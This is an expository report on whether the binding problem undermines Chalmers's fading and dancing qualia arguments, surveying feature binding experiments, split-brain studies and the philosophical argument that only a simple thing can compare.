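# The binding problem as an objection to functional substitution

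## Replacing a brain part by part, and what must stay the same

Functional substitution means replacing a part of a system with a different part that gives the same outputs at the same times for every input. Philosophers of mind imagine such substitutions in a human brain to ask whether conscious experience depends on what a brain is made of or only on how its parts affect one another. One objection to the method draws on the binding problem, the question of how a brain that handles colours, shapes and places in many separate parts gives rise to a single awareness of them all.

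Suppose a person sees a ripe strawberry as the same red all over. To keep things simple, suppose also that a different small part of her visual system registers the colour at each spot on the fruit, and that a surgeon replaces these parts one at a time with artificial units that do the same job. After the first operation, one spot depends on an artificial unit. After many more, half of them do. The dispute is over whether she would keep saying that the strawberry looks uniformly red, and whether she would be right. For her to see the fruit as uniform, something in her has to take in many spots together and register that they match. One side holds that it would detect an artificial unit among the original neurons, while the other holds that any unit it could detect was never doing the same job.

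### Organisation, parts and interfaces

The usual definition of "doing the same job" comes from the philosopher David Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. He defines a system's functional organisation as the abstract pattern of cause and effect among its components, regardless of what they are made of. A description of this organisation gives the number of components, the possible states of each, and the rules that connect those states. The rules determine each component's next state from the previous states of all the components and the inputs to the system. They also determine the system's outputs from the components' previous states.

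A toy version of the strawberry case has three components. Detectors A and B each have two states, r and g, which depend on the light from their own spots. The third component, C, is a comparator, meaning whatever takes input from many parts and registers whether they are the same or different. Its rule is:

C(t+1) = "same" if A(t) = B(t), and "different" otherwise.

Any physical system that divides into three parts with these states and these dependencies realises the organisation. For example, r can be a burst of firing in a neuron, a voltage in a chip or an open valve in a water pipe. The list for a brain at the level of neurons would be of the same kind, but with some 10^11 components.

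A real system has many organisations at once, depending on how finely it is divided into parts. At a coarse grain, a brain is two hemispheres that affect each other, and many other things share that two-component organisation. Chalmers therefore uses a grain fine enough to determine all of a system's behavioural capacities and dispositions, and he thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough. Two systems are functional isomorphs when they share their organisation at that grain and are in corresponding states. He adds the condition about states because a sleeping twin might share his organisation but certainly does not share his experiences.

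Isomorphism relates whole systems. The replacement stories also need a standard for single parts, called local equivalence. A replacement is locally equivalent to the original part if it gives the same outputs across its interface for every possible history of inputs. Histories matter because a neuron's response to a signal can depend on earlier inputs, so a chip that matched the neuron in a short test might still respond differently from it an hour later. The interface comprises all the physical influences through which a part affects the rest of the system and the rest affects it. For a neuron, these include at least electrical signals and chemicals.

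Whether a replacement is equivalent to the original depends on where one draws the boundary around the part being replaced. In *Do digital computers feel?*, a post to the Extropy-Chat mailing list, Papaioannou (2017) considers replacing glutamate with glycine. Both are neurotransmitters, small molecules that carry signals from one neuron to the next. If only the glutamate is replaced, the signal fails because glycine does not bind to glutamate receptors. If the receptors are also replaced, with glycine receptors that open similar ion channels, the receiving neuron fires exactly when it would have fired before. Glycine with suitable receptors is therefore locally equivalent to glutamate with its own receptors, although glycine alone is not locally equivalent to glutamate. Papaioannou assumes more generally that if a new part interacts with its neighbours as the old one did, the whole system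 will behave the same way.

The discussion so far has covered only causes and behaviour. *Qualia* is the philosophers' word for the felt qualities of experience, such as what it is like to see red. Few philosophers would deny that qualia exist in the broad sense, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as "the introspectively accessible, phenomenal aspects of our mental lives". In what follows, "redness" and "greenness" mean the felt qualities people normally have when they see red and green things, not properties of light or of objects such as strawberries.

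### The principle of organizational invariance

Chalmers defends the principle of organizational invariance, according to which any functional isomorph of a conscious system has experiences qualitatively identical to those of the original. Some opponents hold that an isomorph made of the wrong material would have no experience at all (absent qualia). Ned Block's example is the population of China, organised so that people play the part of neurons. Others hold that an isomorph might be conscious but see blue where the original sees red, while drawing the same distinctions among colours (inverted qualia). Chalmers grants that both situations are intelligible, and perhaps logically possible, but denies that they can occur under the actual laws of nature. His arguments are meant to show that the alternatives are harder to accept than their defenders expected, and he does not claim to have proved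 his view.

As Mogensen (2025) points out in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, the principle supports only a conditional: if the laws of nature permit isomorphs of a conscious brain in some other material, those isomorphs will have the same experiences. This could be true even if there are no such isomorphs, so the principle does not imply that engineers could build artificial replacements for neurons. Chalmers responds similarly to the worry that neurons do something no silicon device could compute. In that case, a silicon system would not be an isomorph, and the principle would not apply to it.

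The arguments *for* the principle are more vulnerable. They require a series of intermediate systems, each part original and part substitute. Chalmers answers that gradual replacement will surely be possible between some pairs of systems, and that it would be arbitrary for invariance to hold only between those. This seems a fair answer if the obstacle is only an engineering difficulty, such as a lack of room in the skull for the chips, but it is less clearly enough if the obstacle has to do with consciousness itself.

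### Fading qualia

The idea of replacing a brain cell by cell was already about fifteen years old. Pylyshyn used it against John Searle in *The ‘causal power’ of machines* (1980). He thought Searle's view implied that a speaker whose brain cells were gradually replaced by chips would keep talking as before but eventually stop meaning anything by it. Steven Savitt and Cuda (1985) took up the idea in the same dispute. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle described a patient who goes blind as silicon replaces parts of his brain, yet hears his own voice report seeing a red object.

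Chalmers supposes that Robot, a silicon isomorph of himself, has no experience at all, and sets out to refute this. He constructs a series of cases that leads from himself to Robot in very small steps.

In Chalmers's first case, a chip replaces one neuron. Tiny transducers convert the incoming electrical signals and ions into a digital signal, the chip computes on it, and effectors convert the result into the electrical and chemical outputs that the neuron would have produced. In the next case, a second chip replaces a neighbouring neuron. The two chips can exchange digital signals directly, so Chalmers removes the converters between them and keeps only those at the edge of the pair. Neither chip then has a neuron's interface on its own, because its link to the other is digital, so local equivalence now has to hold at the outer boundary of the pair. The same is true of every larger block,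 until no neurons are left (and no glial cells, the brain's other main cell type, if those turn out to matter) and converters remain only where the system meets the body. By hypothesis the organisation never changes, so the behaviour stays the same too.

Suppose that Chalmers is at a basketball game, where he sees the players' uniforms as bright red and yellow, and that Robot, in the same seat, has no experience at all. Then experience must disappear somewhere along the series between them.

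Experience might disappear all at once, when a single neuron is replaced. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe. One could then switch a whole field of experience off and on by swapping one neuron for its chip and back, and the laws of nature would contain a brute discontinuity unlike any known elsewhere. Any cut-off point would also be arbitrary. Small causes can have very large effects in nonlinear systems, but Chalmers says the large effect still passes through intermediate values, so the comparison leads back to gradual fading.

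If experience fades along the series, then a system halfway along, which Chalmers calls Joe, sees a tepid pink where Chalmers sees bright red and hears a distant rumble instead of a roaring crowd. Yet Joe is a functional isomorph, so he exclaims about the bright uniforms just as Chalmers does and discriminates the same shades. On a functional account of judgement, he also judges that his experience is vivid. He would then be conscious and rational, with no malfunction in his thinking, but wrong about everything he is experiencing. Chalmers thinks this is much less plausible than the alternative, though some philosophers disagree. He concludes that the qualia do not fade, and that Joe and Robot both have experience as rich as his own.

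The reasoning doesn't depend on silicon. Chalmers also imagines replacing the neurons with tiny people, a case much like Block's China. He then has fewer and fewer people do the work, using written records of each component's state, until a single clerk does it all. If the marks on paper keep the same pattern of causal relations, the argument still applies, although he would not expect the clerk to be the one who has the experiences.

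### Dancing qualia

The Fading Qualia Argument does not rule out inverted qualia. If Robot saw blue where Chalmers sees red, the systems in between could see intermediate hues as vivid and as distinct from one another as his, and none of them would be systematically mistaken about their experiences. Chalmers has a separate argument against inverted qualia.

If Chalmers's isomorph does see blue, then dividing the series at every tenth of the brain gives ten steps from red to blue. The two colours are too different for ten unnoticeable steps to connect them, so at least one step must make a difference that a person would notice if she had both experiences. The systems on either side of that step differ in at most a tenth of their material. Chalmers supposes that he is one of them and calls the other Bill. For illustration, Chalmers sees red and Bill sees blue, and the only physical difference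 between them is that Bill has a silicon circuit where Chalmers has a neural one.

Next, a surgeon installs a copy of Bill's silicon circuit in Chalmers's head as a backup, with a switch that controls whether the neural or the silicon circuit affects the rest of the brain. Both circuits can receive the same inputs, so their states evolve in step. Before the switch is flipped, Chalmers sees a red apple on his desk. Afterwards he is more or less the same system as Bill, with an idle piece of neural tissue attached, so he should see a blue apple. If he flips the switch back and forth, the apple should alternate between red and blue in his experience.

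But his organisation after each flip develops exactly as it would have without the flip, so he has no disposition to start or exclaim, and his attention does not shift. He is looking straight at the apple and does not notice that the colour he sees is changing completely. Chalmers regards this as a reductio of the supposition. He adds that if it could happen at all, it might be happening to everyone now, because the molecular details of our neurons change constantly while their functions stay the same.

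The switched part need not be exactly a tenth of the brain, but it should be small. If the switch controlled half the brain, one could reply that each flip creates a new person, who would not be expected to notice a change. Because the steps are small, the argument cannot exclude a very mild inversion, such as one between two neighbouring shades of dark red, and Chalmers is content to leave that possibility open. In 1995 he considered this the more powerful of his two arguments, but according to Mogensen, he now ranks the Fading Qualia Argument higher.

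### The premise under attack

Zuboff's *What Is a Mind?* condenses the reasoning behind such arguments into a case similar to the strawberry case. A gadget replaces the visual cortex, the region at the back of the brain that receives signals from the eyes, while the rest of mental activity stays the same. Zuboff argues that it would be absurd for the rest to stay the same if the experience were different, so the experience is the same too. One can resist this argument by holding that a person might really lose or change her qualia without noticing.

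The binding objection applies to an earlier step in the argument, the premise that one can replace the parts one at a time while the whole goes on as before. Allsop (2022), in *The relevance of glutamate in color experience*, also a post to Extropy-Chat, lists among the argument's assumptions "that the neuro substitution will succeed", and predicts that it will not. He argues that when someone replaces the first "pixel" of redness with anything else, the system must be able to report that the quality has changed, because a system that could not would lack something that conscious colour vision requires.

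Partial replacement matters more to this objection than it does to Chalmers. In the Dancing Qualia case, the subject would have to compare what he sees now with what he saw a moment ago. In the strawberry case, the original redness and whatever the substitute supplies are present together, and Allsop holds, in the exchange that Papaioannou was answering, that being aware of both at once is what makes comparison possible. In the toy organisation, he claims, C works on redness and greenness themselves, not on states that merely carry the labels r and g, so a unit without redness cannot give C what the original gave it. If that is right, no such unit is locally equivalent to the part it replaces, and the series from Chalmers to Robot fails at its first step, so the cases of Joe and Bill never arise. The principle of organizational invariance could still be true, since it is a conditional, but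 these two arguments would no longer give a reason to believe it of silicon.

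## Three things called binding

The word "binding" is used for three things, which this report calls comparison, feature binding and phenomenal unity. It is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another. Allsop's "binding system" is a comparator, and comparison means registering that items are the same or different. Most scientific work on binding is about feature binding, which is how the brain assigns features such as colour and shape to the right object. Philosophers who write about the unity of consciousness usually mean phenomenal unity, which is having several experiences together as parts of one, as when a person sees a strawberry while hearing music.

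### Feature binding

*The Binding Problem 2.0* (Yu and Lau, 2023) gives the example of a red circle and a blue square. A brain that registered only "red, blue, circle, square" would be in the same state when looking at a red square and a blue circle. Feature binding fails when someone gets the features right but combines them wrongly.

The difficulty arises because some visual neurons respond to an object's orientation whatever its colour, and others respond to its colour whatever its shape, as Reynolds and Desimone (1999) explain in *The Role of Neural Mechanisms of Attention in Solving the Binding Problem*. This would cause little trouble if each neuron responded to only one small spot, because the brain could then pair the colour and shape neurons for each spot. But a neuron's receptive field, the part of the visual field that affects its firing, gets larger at later stages of the pathway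 that recognises objects, and in the last stage it can cover the whole centre of the visual field. A neuron for "vertical" and a neuron for "red" may then both be active even though the vertical object is blue. No wrong pairing is possible with only one object in view, but the number of possible wrong pairings grows exponentially with the number of objects.

People do make such mistakes. In *Visual Coding of Features and Objects*, the psychologist Anne Treisman describes an experiment she and Schmidt published in 1982. Participants saw a display of digits and coloured letters for about 200 milliseconds. They had to report the digits first and then any coloured letters they had seen. The digit task kept them from attending to each letter in turn. On about a third of trials they reported an illusory conjunction, such as a green T when the T was another colour and a different letter was green.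 They reported correct combinations only slightly more often.

Treisman's explanation, feature integration theory, is that early vision registers colours in one set of maps and orientations in another. Activity in the "red" map indicates that something in view is red, but not which shape the red goes with. When a person attends to a place, the features there become available together, and this ties them into one object. In another of her experiments, participants looked for either an orange letter or an H among red O's and blue X's, and reported which target they saw and where. When they misplaced the target by more than one square of the grid, they still identified it correctly around 70 percent of the time.

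Attention's role in these errors is less certain than the errors themselves. According to *Illusory conjunctions*, a later attempt to repeat the 1982 result under tighter conditions, the original experiment changed other things along with attention, including how long the display lasted and how soon participants reported what they saw. Evidence from brain injury is less open to this worry because researchers can compare the two sides of the same person's vision. *Attention and Feature Integration* describes a patient with damage to one parietal lobe, a region towards the top and back of the brain that is important for attention to places. While she did a digit task in the middle of the display, she made many more illusory conjunctions on the side opposite the damage than on the other. Without the digit task, errors on the affected side fell sharply.

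In *Neural Correlates of Visual Feature Binding*, Ro, Pierce and colleagues (2025) tested whether participants who report illusory conjunctions are only guessing. Their 18 participants saw a triangle and a diamond of different colours for 150 milliseconds, with a small T on either side. They first said whether the Ts had the same orientation, and then chose the triangle's colour and orientation from six options. They were right on 35.29% of trials, and on 23.17% they made an illusory conjunction, giving the right orientation with the diamond's colour. The other four options together made up 41.54%, an average of about 10% each, which is less than half the rate of illusory conjunctions. Ro and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that allows for people who missed the triangle's colour and guessed it. With it, they estimated the probability of combining colour and orientation correctly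 at 0.58, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

Ro and colleagues conclude that many of the errors were probably real illusory conjunctions. But the model does not show exactly what the participants experienced. Participants who failed to bind the features would choose "blue triangle" if they clearly saw one, but they might also choose it if they noticed red and blue without any impression of which shape had which colour.

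People with some brain injuries make the same errors even when they have plenty of time to look. In 1995 Friedman-Hill, Robertson and Treisman described a patient known as R.M., who had Bálint's syndrome. This rare condition follows damage to both parietal lobes, and people with it typically see one object at a time and have trouble saying where it is. R.M. had had two strokes, which left his frontal and temporal lobes intact. According to Reynolds and Desimone, he often mixed up the identities and colours of two letters even when he had up to ten seconds to look at them. For example, he described a red X and a yellow O as a yellow X, according to UC Davis' statement about the research, *Patient Reveals Clues to How Brain 'Binds' Images Together*. At other times he told the researchers that "the color is floating off to one side".

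R.M. also had difficulty with motion. *Illusory Conjunctions of Color and Motion With Shape Following Bilateral Parietal Lesions* describes a later experiment in which he looked at two letters that moved in different ways. He often reported the shape of one with the motion of the other. When he had to combine colour, motion and shape, getting two of them right did not guarantee that he would get the third. It seems that binding can succeed for some of an object's features while it fails for others.

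Failures of feature binding are fairly easy to find in behaviour. If a brain operation left someone with R.M.'s difficulty, a psychologist could discover it by showing her a few coloured letters. But the strawberry case does not obviously involve feature binding. If every spot on the fruit is the same red, there is no second colour to assign to the wrong spot. Allsop needs a claim about how a person registers that the spots match, and illusory conjunctions are not evidence about that.

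### Synchrony, enhanced firing and the modular picture

The best-known theory of how neurons bind features is binding by synchrony, which Yu and Lau credit to Christoph von der Malsburg and Wolf Singer. Suppose the neurons for "red" and "circle" fire at the same moments, while those for "blue" and "square" fire together at slightly different moments. The timing then shows which features belong together, so the brain does not need a separate neuron for red circles. Jones (2016), in *Neuroelectrical Approaches To Binding Problems*, traces the evidence to Gray, König, Engel and Singer, who found in 1989 that neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex fired in synchrony when the patterns they responded to moved together.

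Jones cites several later experiments that found no correlation between synchrony and feature binding. He also reports Valerie Hardcastle's objection that in the 1989 data, shape neurons synchronised with one another but not with colour neurons. Neurons also fire in synchrony during anaesthesia and seizures, when people are unconscious. Scholte and de Haan (2025), in *Beyond binding*, consider the theory largely refuted. They say synchrony at the relevant frequencies (30 to 70 cycles per second) is too weak to link neurons in different brain regions, or even neurons more than a few millimetres apart in the same region. Cortical neurons also seem to combine inputs equally well whether they arrive together or up to 100 milliseconds apart, which would make precise timing a poor signal.

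Goldfarb and Treisman add a logical difficulty, which Jones quotes. Suppose a display contains a red X and a blue X. To bind each color to its letter, the neurons for "X" would have to fire in step with both the neurons for "red" and the neurons for "blue". But then the "red" and "blue" neurons would also fire in step with each other, and the timing would no longer distinguish the two letters. The same difficulty applies to the strawberry, where the same quality appears in many places at once.

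Pieter Roelfsema defends a rival account, in which neurons mark features as belonging together by firing more rather than by firing in step. When a person attends to the red circle, the neurons for "red" and "circle" both raise their firing rates, even if they are in different areas. Scholte and de Haan describe the increase as spreading backwards from later visual areas to earlier ones, and sideways within each area. The account correctly predicts that attending to one feature of an object also enhances the processing of its other features.

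Recordings from monkeys fit this account reasonably well. Reynolds and Desimone describe experiments in which two stimuli fell within one neuron's receptive field. When the monkey attended elsewhere, the neuron's response lay between its responses to each stimulus alone. When the monkey attended to one of the two, the response moved almost exactly to the level for that stimulus alone, so it was clear which object the neuron's activity concerned.

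Enhanced firing binds only one object at a time. If the neurons for a red circle and a blue square all raised their rates together, those rates would no longer indicate whether the circle was red or blue. The account is therefore better at explaining how someone can tell that the circle is red than how she can be aware of both objects together. She may never be aware of quite as much at once as she supposes, but that would need separate evidence.

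A simpler idea is convergence, in which single neurons or groups of neurons respond to whole combinations of features, such as red and round. This would work for familiar objects, but there are far too many possible combinations for each to have its own detector. Yu and Lau add that people can bind features in combinations they have never met, and can see two nearly identical things as separate. They favour *indexicals*, mental pointers that stand for an object without describing it and connect temporarily to its features. They say it is still an open question whether an indexical is a group of neurons or a pattern of synchrony.

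Scholte and de Haan think these theories wrongly assume that the brain processes colour, shape and motion separately and then has to put them back together. They cite recordings in which the same neurons respond to several features, and their own study of more than 300 stroke patients. That study measured eight visual abilities, including the perception of colour, shape, texture and motion, and found no consistent link between a loss of any one of them and damage to a particular region. It did find the expected link between damage to early visual areas and blind regions in the visual field, so the method could detect at least some links of this kind. On their view, the visual cortex represents patterns of features that go together in nature, such as the colour and texture of a fruit. They think illusory conjunctions occur mainly because experimenters briefly show arbitrary combinations of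 features that would not occur in nature.

This is a good objection to the picture of a brain with one area for each feature, but a less convincing reason to think that there is no binding problem. R.M. made his errors during long viewing, so brief displays cannot be the whole explanation, though coloured letters are arbitrary combinations. Even if a neuron responds to both colour and shape, its response doesn't determine which of two objects in its receptive field is red. Scholte and de Haan themselves accept that one must still explain how coherent experience arises from activity spread across many neurons. *Feature Binding and Object Perception*, a philosophical paper, separates the issues differently, denying that explaining the unity of our awareness of objects requires solving a feature binding problem.

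### Comparison

The comparator C in the toy organisation does not need to assign colours to shapes. Human vision also seems able to register some differences without binding. In Treisman's search experiments, people found a green item among non-green items equally quickly however many other items there were. When they looked for a green T among other green letters and Ts of other colours, neither colour nor shape alone identified the target, and each extra item added about 60 milliseconds to the search. A single odd-coloured spot on a strawberry should therefore be easy to notice if the neurons responding to it send different signals from their neighbours. Allsop and his critics disagree about whether an artificial unit could send the same signals as those neurons, not about how well people spot differences.

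To register that two things are alike, a person has to register that there are two of them. When two identical items appear within a very short time, people often fail to report the second, an effect called repetition blindness that Coslett and Lie discuss in *Simultanagnosia* (2007). One explanation is that people register the type of item but do not pick out its two instances. Similarly, a signal for "red" that only got stronger as more red things came into view would not by itself distinguish two red spots from one larger or brighter spot. This is one reason Yu and Lau want pointers to objects as well as representations of their features.

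A person may also be unable to compare two items because she is aware of only one. Coslett and Lie studied K.E., a patient with damage to both parietal lobes who had simultanagnosia, the inability to see more than one item in an array. Even with unlimited time to look at two words, pictures or letters, he typically reported both on fewer than half of the trials. On the other trials he could name only one, so he could hardly have said whether the two matched.

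The clearest failure of comparison would be in someone who could identify each of two items but could not say whether they were the same. Her feature binding could be intact, since she might correctly describe a red circle and then a red square. An experimenter could detect the failure by asking her many times whether two items were the same or different and checking whether she did better than chance. Something close to this happens in people who have had surgery to separate their cerebral hemispheres.

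### Phenomenal unity and the split brain

Theories of feature binding and comparison describe how neurons work together. Jones argues that this leaves the harder question of how unity among neural processes yields a unified experience. His own answer appeals to the brain's electromagnetic field. But one needs to know what a unified experience would be before asking how neural processes yield it.

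In *What Is the Unity of Consciousness?* (2003), Tim Bayne and David Chalmers define phenomenal unity by a relation they call subsumption. Suppose someone sees a red strawberry and hears a piano. There is something it is like for her to have each experience. If the two are unified, there is also something it is like for her to have both together, and this larger experience subsumes the other two. If one person sees the strawberry and another hears the piano, no experience subsumes both. Bayne and Chalmers are sympathetic to the stronger thesis that one total experience subsumes everything a subject is experiencing at a given time. This thesis doesn't by itself imply phenomenal holism, the view that the parts are conscious only because the whole is.

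Phenomenal unity would fail if a person had experience A and experience B at the same time but no experience of A and B together. It is unclear how anyone would find this out, because a person cannot easily report that two of her experiences are separate when reporting on both requires her to bring them together somehow. Bayne and Chalmers therefore distinguish phenomenal unity from access unity, which holds when information from several experiences is jointly available for reasoning, speech and action. Behavioural tests measure access unity. A breakdown in access unity may be evidence of phenomenal disunity, but it does not logically imply it.

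Split-brain patients are the hard case. To treat their severe epilepsy, surgeons have cut the corpus callosum, the large bundle of fibres that joins the brain's two hemispheres. Each hemisphere receives signals mainly from the opposite half of the visual field. If a patient looks straight ahead while one picture appears briefly on the left and another on the right, she typically cannot say whether they match. In the classic descriptions, she can name only the picture on the right, because the left hemisphere usually controls speech, but she can respond to the picture on the left with her left hand. Many people have concluded that such patients have two streams of consciousness, at least during the experiments.

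*Split brain* (Pinto and colleagues, 2017) reported results that fit this conclusion badly. It tested two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut. As expected, the patients could not compare stimuli across the two halves of the visual field. But whether they responded in words or with either hand, they could report that a stimulus had appeared anywhere in the visual field, and they located and identified it well above chance. The pattern was the same when they were confident in their answers. Pinto and colleagues concluded that cutting the connections had divided visual perception without creating two conscious perceivers.

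The responses can be explained in other ways. Some pathways between the hemispheres run below the cortex and survive the operation, and each hemisphere has some control over the hand on its own side. One hemisphere might also pick up cues from the other, such as a slight movement of the eyes or face. Two conscious perceivers who shared a little information in these ways could perhaps locate and name simple stimuli on both sides. But a supporter of two streams then has to explain why the hemispheres could share enough information to name a stimulus but not enough to compare it with another. Results from two patients also can't show that everyone who has the operation is the same.

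If a split-brain patient has only one stream of consciousness, she may experience both pictures together but be unable to compare them because the processes that would match them are not connected. If her consciousness is divided, she cannot compare the pictures because no single experience contains both. Both explanations predict the same wrong answers on the matching task, so her failure does not by itself show that her experience is divided.

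A system's success at comparison also leaves open whether its experience is unified. A fruit-sorting machine with two light sensors and a circuit that follows C's rule could reject strawberries with unripe patches, and it would be right whenever its sensors were. Someone could understand exactly how it worked and still doubt that it had any experience, let alone a single experience of both patches. In a partly replaced brain, the comparator might likewise register correctly that the light from every spot on the strawberry is the same. People could agree on that and still disagree about whether the brain had one experience of the whole fruit, several experiences of different parts of it, or none.

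## The argument that only a single thing can compare

Allsop's claim that one system must take in the original redness and the substitute together belongs to a tradition that goes back to Plato. Philosophers in this tradition have argued that only a single thing can make comparisons, and many concluded that a mind cannot have parts. If they were right, the material of the artificial units would hardly matter, because nothing made of many pieces, whether neurons or chips, could notice that the strawberry is red all over.

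### From Plato to William James

In Plato's *Theaetetus*, Socrates asks whether people perceive *by* their eyes and ears or only *through* them, and he prefers "through". He says it would be strange if a person's senses were like the soldiers in the wooden horse at Troy and did not unite in some one power, which may be the soul or something else. He then asks how anyone grasps that a sound and a colour are two things, or that they are unlike, when neither sight nor hearing perceives both. Theaetetus answers that no special organ does this, and that the soul considers such matters by itself. *Soul's Silent Dialogue*, a study of the dialogue, interprets the passage to mean that the senses only supply experiences, which the soul identifies and compares. Socrates does not claim in this passage that the soul has no parts.

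Aristotle, in *De Anima*, asks how we tell sweet from white. If two separate things could do this between them, he argues, the difference would be apparent even when one person tasted the sweet thing and another saw the white one. Both qualities must therefore be present to something "one and single". He also asks how sweet and white can affect an undivided thing in two different ways at the same moment. He answers by comparing it to a point on a line, which is one point but can be both the end of one stretch and the beginning of the next. So even in this early version of the argument, the thing that compares is one in one respect and two in another.

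The English philosopher Samuel Clarke drew a stronger conclusion in public letters he exchanged with Anthony Collins, a follower of John Locke, starting in 1707. According to *Can Matter Think?*, a study of the letters, Clarke argued that consciousness must belong to something indivisible, and matter is always divisible. He thought that if a brain were conscious, each of its particles would have to be conscious too, and a person would be many minds. Collins replied that a whole can have a power that none of its parts has, as a rose has a smell that its particles cannot produce when they are apart. Clarke answered that any real quality of a whole must be of the same kind as the qualities of its parts, as the size of a wall is the sum of the sizes of its bricks. He rejected the rose as a counterexample because he thought its smell was a sensation in the person who smells it, not a quality of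 the rose.

Kant discussed the argument in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), in a section on the "second paralogism" (a paralogism is a piece of faulty reasoning). He called it the Achilles, or strongest, of the faulty arguments about the soul. In his example, several beings each think one word of a line of verse, and their separate thoughts do not add up to a thought of the whole line.

A century later, James gave the example its best-known form in *The Principles of Psychology*. Twelve men each learn one word of a twelve-word sentence. However closely they stand and however hard each thinks of his word, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence. James was attacking the theory that mental states consist of many smaller feelings. He held that the thought of a whole sentence is a single undivided state, and he did not infer from the example that there is a soul.

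### Testing the steps

The argument has two premises and draws two conclusions from them:

1. Comparing two items requires access to both.
2. If two separate things each hold one of the items, neither has access to both.
3. So whatever compares the items is one thing.
4. So whatever compares the items has no separate parts.

Comparing two items surely requires access to both, but the access can be indirect. A person who compares today's strawberry with yesterday's has only a memory of yesterday's, and a fingerprint examiner may work entirely from photographs. Comparison seems to require something that varies reliably with each item, as a detector's signal does. Allsop needs the stronger claim that the redness itself must be present to whatever compares, and the traditional argument does not establish this. Aristotle's point would hold equally well if the senses sent only coded messages to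 the thing that compares them.

The premise about separate things is true only if "separate" means isolated rather than merely distinct. Suppose Anna sees one strawberry and Ben sees another. If they never communicate, neither can say whether the strawberries match. But if Anna telephones Ben and describes hers well enough, he can. The parts of a brain are distinct, but except in split-brain patients, they are far from isolated.

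James's men are isolated too, since each knows only his own word. If each man calls out his word, all twelve can think of the whole sentence. A defender of the argument can reply that this produces twelve thoughts of the sentence, one in each man, and none in the group. When people pool what they know, the comparing seems to happen inside one of them. The defender can then argue that the same is true of a brain, so that if it compares two colours, some part of it must receive signals about both. If that part has smaller parts, one of those must receive both signals, and so on until we reach something that has no parts.

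This reasoning assumes that a whole can compare two items only if some part of it has access to both. A staircase light with one switch at the bottom of the stairs and another at the top is a counterexample. Two wires run between the switches, and each switch connects to one wire or the other. Current reaches the lamp only if both switches connect to the same wire, so the lamp is lit when their settings match and dark when they differ. The circuit as a whole compares the settings, although no part of it has access to both. Each switch responds only to its own lever, and the lamp receives the same current whichever wire carries it.

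The conclusion that whatever compares is one thing is acceptable if "one thing" can mean one connected system, such as the staircase circuit. But the final step, which is the weakest point in the argument, works only if "one thing" means something without parts, and none of the premises support that. One could answer that a staircase light does not *notice* anything, and that conscious comparison is different. That may be so, but then the argument rests on a claim about consciousness, not on the need to compare.

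Kant objected to the same step, the assumption that many representations can make up one thought only if they all belong to a subject without parts. He thought nobody could prove this by analysing the concepts involved, because these allow that several substances acting together could produce the unity of a thought, as the motion of a body is the combined motion of its parts. Experience cannot prove it either, because experience never shows that something *must* be so.

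Kant also explained why the conclusion is tempting. When I think of something as composite, I am the one who puts its parts together, so I do not encounter myself as another thing to be put together. The "I" that accompanies all my thoughts contains no variety, so it is natural to infer that it refers to something without parts. But the "I" is simple because it contains almost no information about what it refers to. The word "it" is simple in the same way, yet people can use it to refer to a city. Kant concludes that the argument gives us no knowledge of whether the thinking subject has parts.

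### Barnett and Hasker

Few contemporary philosophers believe that conscious beings are simple, meaning that they have no parts. Barnett, in *You are Simple*, tries to make the view credible again without relying on comparison. If two people each pinch their own arm, each feels a pain, but the pair feels nothing. Barnett takes it to be obvious that no pair of people could itself be conscious, and asks why. A pair might have too few parts, the wrong kind of parts, or parts related in the wrong way. Or it might be a mere collection, whereas a conscious being is a structure, like a bowl that would no longer exist if someone scattered its atoms. Barnett argues that these explanations are not enough, even in combination, and concludes that the best remaining explanation is that a pair of people isn't simple.

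Barnett's most vivid case concerns relations. Scientists shrink two people to the size of Paul McCartney's brain hemispheres and train them to exchange the same signals with each other, and with the surrounding nerves, as the hemispheres did. The two people then take the hemispheres' places. When someone pinches McCartney's arm, his head turns towards it and his mouth says "Stop that!" Barnett allows that McCartney might survive the operation and remain conscious, but he finds it absurd that the pair of people in the skull might itself be conscious.

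The explanations might succeed together even if each fails alone, so Barnett moves from a pair of people to a brain in stages. He imagines billions of tiny men who replace a person's neurons one at a time and work together as the neurons did. He finds the idea that the structure they form could taste blueberries as absurd as the idea that a pair of people could. Finally, he considers an ordinary human body. Seen through magical goggles that reveal its subatomic particles, McCartney's body would look like a galaxy of widely spaced stars. Barnett thinks the idea that this system of particles tastes French fries is no less absurd than the idea that a galaxy does.

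Barnett's earlier paper, *The Simplicity Intuition and Its Hidden Influence on Philosophy of Mind* (2008), traces several famous judgements to the same intuition, including Block's judgement about the population of China. If Block's judgement comes from a general resistance to the idea that a composite could be conscious, it counts equally against a brain of ordinary neurons and is no special objection to functional substitution.

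Chalmers has an answer to each of these cases. Two people can send the same overall signals as two hemispheres without sharing a brain's organisation at the level of neurons, so he can agree that they are not conscious as a pair. Tiny men who each replace a single neuron preserve that organisation, and he accepts that the whole system is then conscious. Barnett would call this absurd, but he says that his argument has "escape routes" and that he does not expect to persuade a confident materialist.

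Other critics accept that pairs of people are not conscious but explain it differently. One suggestion is that no conscious thing can be part of another conscious thing. Two people would then fail to form a conscious pair because each is already conscious, while neurons, which presumably are not conscious, could still form a conscious brain. Hilary Putnam built a similar condition into his early functionalism to exclude swarms of bees. Barnett objects that such a condition goes against the spirit of functionalism, which holds that the nature of the parts shouldn't matter. The objection is fair against Putnam, but a materialist who isn't a functionalist can ignore it.

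Rory Madden offers another explanation, which Mills (2020) examines in *Consciousness and Topology*. Madden holds that we ordinarily think of a conscious subject as physically connected, and a pair of people is in two pieces. This fits our reaction to pairs and to scattered neurons. It fits our reaction to the goggles less well, unless seeing the gaps between particles makes us forget that the body is connected in the ordinary sense. In *Why There is No Us in Consciousness*, Rickabaugh (2025) replies to the objections to Barnett's argument and maintains that none of them has defeated it.

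The goggles raise a more basic doubt, because a person wearing them would also find it hard to believe that the cloud of particles was digesting its lunch or writing a song. Barnett says the absurdity depends on whether a thing is *presented* to us as composite, not on how many parts it has or what they are. That is good reason to think our reaction depends on how we picture a thing, but much weaker reason to think the thing cannot be conscious. Barnett could reply that we know how moving particles add up to digestion, while nobody can explain how they add up to the taste of French fries. But his case would then depend on how hard it is to explain experience in physical terms, and it is no easier to explain how something without parts tastes French fries.

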